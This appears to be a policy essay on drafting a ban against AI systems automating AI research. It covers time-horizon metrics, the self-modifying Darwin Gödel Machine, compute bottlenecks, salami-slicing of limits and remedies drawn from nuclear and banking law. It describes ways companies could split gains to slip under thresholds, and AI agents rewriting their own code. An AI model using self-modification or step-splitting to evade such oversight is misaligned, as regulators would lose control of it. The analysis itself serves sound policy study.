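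METR combines results from many tasks into one measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses this trend to estimate how fast the work left to people shrinks. If AI research contains long tasks in the same proportions as METR's test set, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The share of work that only people could do would fall from 50% to 20% after one doubling and to 8% after two. This assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, which is doubtful, since the agents in Epoch AI's test also struggled to come up with a new idea.

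Companies can also measure how much of their own research AI has automated. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check them.

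All of these figures describe how well AI does research now. Burtsev objects that benchmarks don't measure how much a gain in research ability raises the productivity of later AI development, which is the effect the ban is meant to prevent. Burtsev's own measure of ability at least captures efficiency as well as new skills. It tracks the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. If one task falls from $100 to $50 and another from $40 to $10, the gains are 2-fold and 4-fold, with a geometric mean of 2.8-fold. An inspector could run such a test on each new model, though someone would have to choose the tasks and keep them secret from the developers.

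### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In one existing system, a better benchmark score is also a greater power to change itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had earlier described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with trial and selection:

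1. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions.
2. It picks an agent from its archive, and that agent edits its own code to produce a modified copy.
3. It tests the copy on programming problems.
4. It adds the copy to the archive if the copy still works as a coding agent, and returns to step 2.

The best agent's score on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%. Editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software should also get better at modifying itself. As a check, the original agent made all the edits in a separate run, and scores rose less.

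The draft rule would clearly prohibit this system but would have trouble distinguishing it from commercial software development. A company that sells a coding assistant also rewrites the assistant's tools and instructions to raise its score on tests like SWE-bench, increasingly with the assistant's help. This produces the same gain in research ability whether or not the company wants it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is far from an intelligence explosion. It never changes the language model inside the agents, which limits how far they can improve. Zhang and colleagues note that it also depends on external benchmarks and on evaluation criteria that people designed. It falls between their weak and strong self-improvement, because the editing agent improves while the rules for choosing and testing agents stay fixed.

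A high score doesn't guarantee good descendants, either. A later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, therefore evaluates an agent by estimating the long-term success of its whole line of descendants. This is closer to what an inspector enforcing the ban would need to measure. But to use the method, the inspector would have to let the agent modify itself over several generations, which the ban prohibits.

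### Whether computing power holds r below 1

A ban on research ability would matter less if a shortage of chips stopped AI self-improvement from accelerating. That depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same, and the two inputs start out equally important. In the standard formula, research output rises 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and just under twofold if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double output.

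Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, the two could easily replace each other, but in a version that accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they could not. Chan and colleagues conclude that the available data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must.

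Eth and Davidson think researchers could work around limited computing power. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Improvements to prompts and tools need little computation. Eth and Davidson also note that companies probably won't stop buying chips when AI takes over research, which makes acceleration more likely than calculations with fixed hardware suggest. The argument that scarce computing power would prevent acceleration is therefore strongest if a law also limits chips, but then the limit on chips would be responsible for much of the effect.

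A law could not sensibly allow research automation while r is below 1 and forbid it when r is above 1, because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and r will change over time. But a ban on gains in research ability doesn't require anyone to calculate r. METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including limits on data, computing power and experiments, finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Someone who considers that outcome catastrophic could reasonably want a ban before the estimates improve, while someone who gives more weight to the benefits of faster research could just as reasonably want better evidence first.

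Better evidence can be obtained. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions for an explosion hold, more than all the other inputs combined. Current estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Companies already have these figures, which would help to estimate r.

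### Separating research from coding and reasoning

The strongest objection to the rule is that it may cover every general-purpose model. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and reasoning about results, which are also what customers pay for. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), as an ordinary user, asked an AI system in general terms to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch with no further help, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The small model was poor because the system had little computing power. A ban on models able to do this would cover products already on sale.

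Research might still require some skills of its own. In the explanation for its web game *RSI Simulator*, the investment firm Paradigm writes that the first intelligence explosion could be "narrow", based on skills specific to AI research that don't fully carry over to other work. METR lists skills specific to research among the reasons an acceleration could fizzle. A ban could target research ability precisely if it is largely separate from other abilities, but then the explosion it prevents might have stayed narrow anyway. If research ability is mostly general, the ban would have to cover general AI, though the explosion would also be much more consequential.

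A drafter could respond by forbidding a kind of training instead of an ability. Companies could keep teaching models to program and reason, but could not train them on tasks taken from AI research. The ban would cover rewarding a model for speeding up a training run or designing a better reward function, and training it on records of how the company's own researchers work. Inspectors could check compliance without judging how good a model is at research. They would read the list of training tasks, as they would read the list of approved techniques under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

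Such a ban might have an effect, because AI research is unusually easy to train for. Chan and colleagues note that it is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do this work. Without that data, models would have to rely on what they learned elsewhere. We don't know how much this would slow them, and Conitzer's experience suggests that they would keep a good deal of ability. The drafter would also have to classify tasks such as writing faster code for graphics chips, which is ordinary programming at a video game company and research engineering at an AI company.

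The ban would also hinder safety research. The Anthropic agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one used the same skills as agents that make models more capable, proposing methods, running experiments and comparing scores. An exemption for safety tasks would let a company keep training those skills, and a model trained to run safety experiments could also run capability experiments.

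## Gradual change and salami-slicing

AI companies went from autocompletion to automated experiments in many small steps. An engineer who lets an agent write one more function this week than last week has barely changed how the company works, but enough steps of that size lead to an AI system that designs and trains its successor alone. This is a problem for every test of where a ban should begin, whether the test is based on the number of human decisions, speed or research ability.

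The ancient Greeks knew the problem as the sorites paradox, after their word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so someone who removes grains one at a time should still have a heap when a single grain is left. Applied to AI research, the argument goes:

1. A company may use AI to finish a programmer's line of code.
2. If one way of doing research is legal, another that gives AI one more small task is legal too.
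3. Therefore, a company may let an AI system build its successor with nobody involved.

The argument also works backwards. If it is illegal to let AI build its successor alone, and giving one small task back to a person can't make it legal, then autocompletion is illegal too. The two conclusions can't both be right, so the assumption about small steps must fail somewhere. Philosophers disagree about how. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but that nobody can know it. Others think that "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed. A legislature can leave the question open, because it can choose where to set the boundary.

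### Rules and standards

Most countries let people vote at 18. The exact number is partly arbitrary, since nobody matures overnight and a voting age of 17 or 19 would work about as well, but it isn't arbitrary that the age is somewhere between 10 and 30. The line is justified because some line in that range is better than none. The drawback is that the law treats two nearly identical people differently, and an AI researcher whose experiment fell just over a limit would have the same complaint.

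The alternative is vaguer wording that a court interprets later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, gets its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, gets it afterwards, when someone judges a particular driver's conduct. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and apply, so rules cost less overall for conduct that happens often.

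On that reasoning, rules suit the thousands of code changes that an AI company makes, and a standard could cover a handful of large training runs. But judging a training run afterwards is little use if it has already caused a disaster. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post about banning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), points out that ordinary law can tolerate vague wording because society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial. The post predicts that company lawyers would look for the grey areas in a vague ban, much as multinationals' lawyers do with tax law. It asks for exact thresholds like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

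One weakness of an exact threshold is that companies know precisely how far they can go. They can also reach a forbidden result through steps that are each too small to be forbidden, which is called salami-slicing. For example, someone could take eight kilograms of plutonium from a store one kilogram at a time.

### Eight gains of 10%

Suppose a law forbids any use of AI that doubles the speed of a company's research, and the company makes eight changes that each speed up its research by 10%. After seven changes, its research is 1.95 times as fast as at the start, and after the eighth it is 2.14 times as fast. An inspector who compares each change with the situation just before it sees only 10% increases, and would have to compare with the starting speed to find that the eighth change crossed the limit.

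The law also has to specify how to combine the gains. Eight gains of 10% make a legal 1.8-fold speedup if they are added, but an illegal 2.14-fold speedup if they are multiplied. Multiplying is right if each gain applies on top of the earlier ones, but it overstates the total if two changes relieve the same bottleneck. Measuring the whole company's speed against its starting point avoids this choice, but not measurement error. With gains of 1%, the company would need 70 steps to double its speed, and nobody could detect any one of them with estimates as uncertain as METR's.

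Delegation works the same way. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks done one after another, each of which takes a person one day or an agent a tenth of a day. The company moves one task at a time from people to agents.

| Tasks moved to agents | Length of the project in days | Speed relative to the start | Gain from the latest task moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.1 | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 55 | 1.82 | 1.6% |
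| 55 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1.8% |
| 56 | 49.6 | 2.02 | 1.8% |
| 99 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9% |

Research passes twice its original speed when the company moves the fifty-sixth task, which is no different from the fifty-fifth. Each move saves the same 0.9 days from a shorter project, so the percentage gains grow, but even the last move adds only 9%. That move also takes the last person out of the project, and it is the only step someone could recognise without counting. A ban that applied only from that step would allow research to run more than nine times as fast as before.

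### Why conspicuous limits hold better

The phrase "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger parts of their own party, "like slices of salami". In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter about Cold War strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a child must have invented the method. A child whose parent says not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, since no more of the child is in the water than before. The child wades at the same depth, then a little deeper, and soon the parent is shouting not to swim out of sight.

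A child's salami-slicing works because the parent has threatened to punish a large violation, and no single step is large enough to be worth a fight. Schelling says this requires "a continuous gradation of activity", with no sharp break between a minor offence and a major one. AI systems' work on AI fits that description closely.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling explains which limits resist such erosion. He imagines several people who each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, without consulting one another, and win a prize if all the answers match. The limit can concern size, targets, frequency or anything else. Schelling predicts that people who choose simple all-or-nothing limits will find others who chose the same one, and that those who choose a particular tonnage will find few or none, because no tonnage is more obvious than another. Extracts from his *Arms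 and Influence* in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) apply this to the Second World War, in which neither side used poison gas in battle. "No gas" needed no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom.

Schelling was writing mainly about enemies who can't negotiate openly. He grants that with enough time and lawyers, two sides could have agreed on a line almost anywhere across Korea, so a written law on AI can be more detailed than an unspoken truce. But his argument still applies to enforcement. A government that finds a rival's training run 3% over a limit will be tempted to let it pass rather than risk a crisis. An all-or-nothing limit can't be exceeded by a small percentage.

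Conspicuous limits are also brittle. Schelling expected that the main inhibition against nuclear weapons might disappear the first time anyone used one in a limited war. He also thought that much of the strength of such a limit comes from tradition. Bows and arrows kill people too, but nobody bans them because everyone expects armies to use them if they are useful. AI companies are now expected to use AI-written code in the same way. Years ago, they passed the simplest limit on AI research, which would be to use no AI at all.

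Schelling suggests that when no clear line is available, it may help to have a reputation for sometimes reacting to small offences. A regulator could copy this by choosing a few companies at random each year and examining everything they had changed since its last visit.

### From 1.8 kilograms to zero

Diplomats faced the problem of small permitted steps when they negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The five recognised nuclear powers said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but discussed among themselves which small explosions to exempt. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the yields they had in mind. The United States wanted 1.8 kg of TNT, Britain about 45 kg, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China officially opposed any threshold but, if there had to be one, would probably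 have wanted something like 500 tons, nearly 280,000 times the American figure.

The American number was based on an engineering standard that counted a warhead as safe if an accidental blow had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kg. This didn't persuade the others. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), they believed that American scientists could learn a lot about weapon design even from explosions that small.

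In the summer of 1995, the Pentagon pushed for a test ban that would allow nuclear explosions of up to 500 tons. France had just announced new tests in the Pacific, which set off protests and boycotts of French wine. Then a panel of experts told the US government that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. On 10 August France dropped its demand for a threshold, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". The Acronym Institute describes a choice between true zero and a much higher figure, with no good answer to how high. Schelling's prize game would predict roughly this outcome, though the protests and the expert panel also mattered a lot.

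The treaty does not use the word "zero". Its first article, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Arms Control Association, a non-profit group, explains that the meaning of zero comes from the negotiating record. The United States had supported the same wording while it still understood "zero" to allow yields of up to 1.8 kg. The public commitment ruled out those small explosions, which the wording alone would not have done. A phrase such as "without human approval" would need a similar record of what its drafters meant.

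Banning nuclear tests of any yield also shifted research to other kinds of experiments. In late 1995, the US Department of Energy announced experiments on warhead components containing small amounts of plutonium, designed to stay short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Germany and Sweden had proposed banning test preparations as well, but opponents objected that nobody could tell them from legitimate activities. The test-ban treaty was still not in force in 2026, thirty years after it opened for signature.

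The biggest difference from AI research is how much a total ban would take away. The expert panel had found that the small explosions were of little use for safety, so the nuclear powers gave up something they could do without. A ban on all AI help would remove a tool from nearly every step of building a model, including the work on making it safe.

### Deposits, gifts and modified models

American banking law sets an arbitrary reporting threshold and punishes people who split transactions to stay under it. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 might make two deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report, which is a crime called structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from the manual of the American bank examiners' council, defines structuring to include transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one person or several, if they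 are "for the purpose of evading" the report. The penalty, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the crime is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The condition about purpose protects innocent customers. Under the manual, banks should check an account's history before assuming that someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and the same amount on Wednesday is structuring. In AI research, this condition would excuse nearly everyone, because research normally proceeds in small steps. Eight honest gains of 10% look exactly like eight evasive ones, and only a careless company would write down that it had split a large gain to avoid the limit. The comparison still suggests setting a low threshold for a duty to report, because a company that loses little by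 reporting has little reason to evade.

American tax law looks at the whole sequence under the step transaction doctrine, which lets courts treat formally separate steps as one. Suppose a father can give any one person $19,000 a year without using up his tax allowance. He gives $19,000 each to his daughter and two friends, and the friends pass their money on to her. A court can treat this as one gift of $57,000. Courts use three tests:

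- Under the binding commitment test, they combine the steps if, when the first one happened, someone was legally bound to take the later ones.
- Under the mutual interdependence test, they combine steps that would have been pointless without the rest of the series.
- Under the end result test, they combine steps that were parts of a single plan to reach the final outcome.

None of these tests works well for the eight gains. Nobody is legally bound to make the next improvement, so the binding commitment test would combine nothing. A gain of 10% is worth having even if no other follows, so the mutual interdependence test wouldn't combine them either. The end result test would combine all eight if the company had planned to double its speed. But every AI company plans to keep improving, so the test would combine every improvement a company ever made.

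The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative limit on how much someone can modify a general-purpose AI model before taking on the legal duties of a provider. The duties apply if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit rises with the original model's training computation, and a company can calculate it before starting work.

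Slicing is still possible in principle. A company could make three modifications, each using 30% of the original computation, and stay under the limit each time while using 90% in total, unless the Commission counted them together. Computation is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what a modification achieves, so the limit misses some of the largest improvements. The training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 used far less computation than training the base model did, yet it produced most of the gain in reasoning.

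### What the remedies cost

Five remedies for AI research draw on these precedents, and companies could find a way round each of them.

**Cumulative accounting** means measuring every company against a fixed starting point, so that eight successive gains of 10% count as one large gain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. One that would work here is for inspectors to test new models for gains in capability that a company's declared methods can't explain, which would spare them from adding up thousands of changes.

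The limit would also restrict companies whose gains are harmless. For example, a small developer would reach it by doubling its speed with methods its larger rivals already use. Measuring everyone against the most advanced company would fix this, but it would let the others catch up freely and then overtake it. An obvious way to evade the limit is to start again with a clean record, by founding a new company or buying the improved tools from a supplier. The record of past gains would therefore have to move with the people, code and models from one firm to the next.

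**A whitelist**, like the draft treaty's list of approved techniques, prohibits small unapproved steps as well as large ones. However, useful and safe ideas must also wait for official approval. The treaty limits this delay by applying the list only to training runs above 10²² FLOP. One of Hugging Face's standard ablations takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so ordinary experiments could continue without approval.

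But that leaves room for forbidden research too. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia chips) or their equivalent to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. A company could invent such methods below the threshold and then describe them as new settings of an approved technique. The company would still run some risk, because confirming that a method works at scale would bring the work under the list.

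**Case-by-case licences** let officials look at the whole situation. Scher suggests that companies register their plans for monitored research in advance, and that inspectors work full-time inside the riskiest organisations, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Hugging Face's hundred or so ablations take a day and a half each. If each needed a week's review before the next could start, the series would last about two years. Licensing whole projects would be much quicker, but a project can drift a long way from its description. Scher also proposes that AI systems screen all the code at such organisations and report only possible violations. This would speed up review, provided that nobody could fool the screening system and inspectors knew every change had gone through it.

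Licensing is also open to the sorites argument. A fair official treats similar applications alike, so a company can ask for slightly more autonomy than the last licence allowed and correctly point out that the difference is tiny. Officials can resist this only by comparing each application with the first licence as well as the most recent one. They would then sometimes have to refuse a request almost identical to one they had approved.

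Setting the line well short of the danger makes errors and small excesses less serious. Suppose the danger begins when research runs at twice its old speed. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic was about 1.5 times its central estimate. With errors of that size, a regulator who wants to be fairly sure that the true figure is below 2 has to act at an estimate of about 1.36. A company would then cross the line with its fourth successive gain of 10%, when its true speed might be only 1.46 times the old one. The law would forgo the harmless research the company could have done between 1.46 and 2.

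A safety margin is hard to defend because it looks like waste. Companies that slightly exceeded the limit would cause no harm, and they would cite this as proof that the limit could safely be raised. Test-ban negotiators could defend a limit of zero because no lower number was possible, but anyone defending a limit of 1.36 has to explain what is wrong with 1.4.

**Scheduled revision** means updating the line at planned times, on the assumption that the first version will be wrong. Any limit on computation needs this, because the limit loosens as the computation needed for a given capability falls. If that amount keeps falling threefold a year, a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the computation that the draft treaty allows, would fit under the treaty's cap after about 15 months. The treaty also lets officials move the boundary between scheduled revisions.

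Revising the limit makes long projects risky, since work that is legal when a team starts may be illegal before it finishes. The law could let approved projects finish under the old rules, but companies would then rush to start projects before each review. Regular reviews also let companies keep asking for a slightly higher limit. A limit that rose by 10% at each annual review would more than double in eight years. To prevent this, the law could require reviewers to justify the total change since the original limit, and could restore that limit automatically if they failed to agree.
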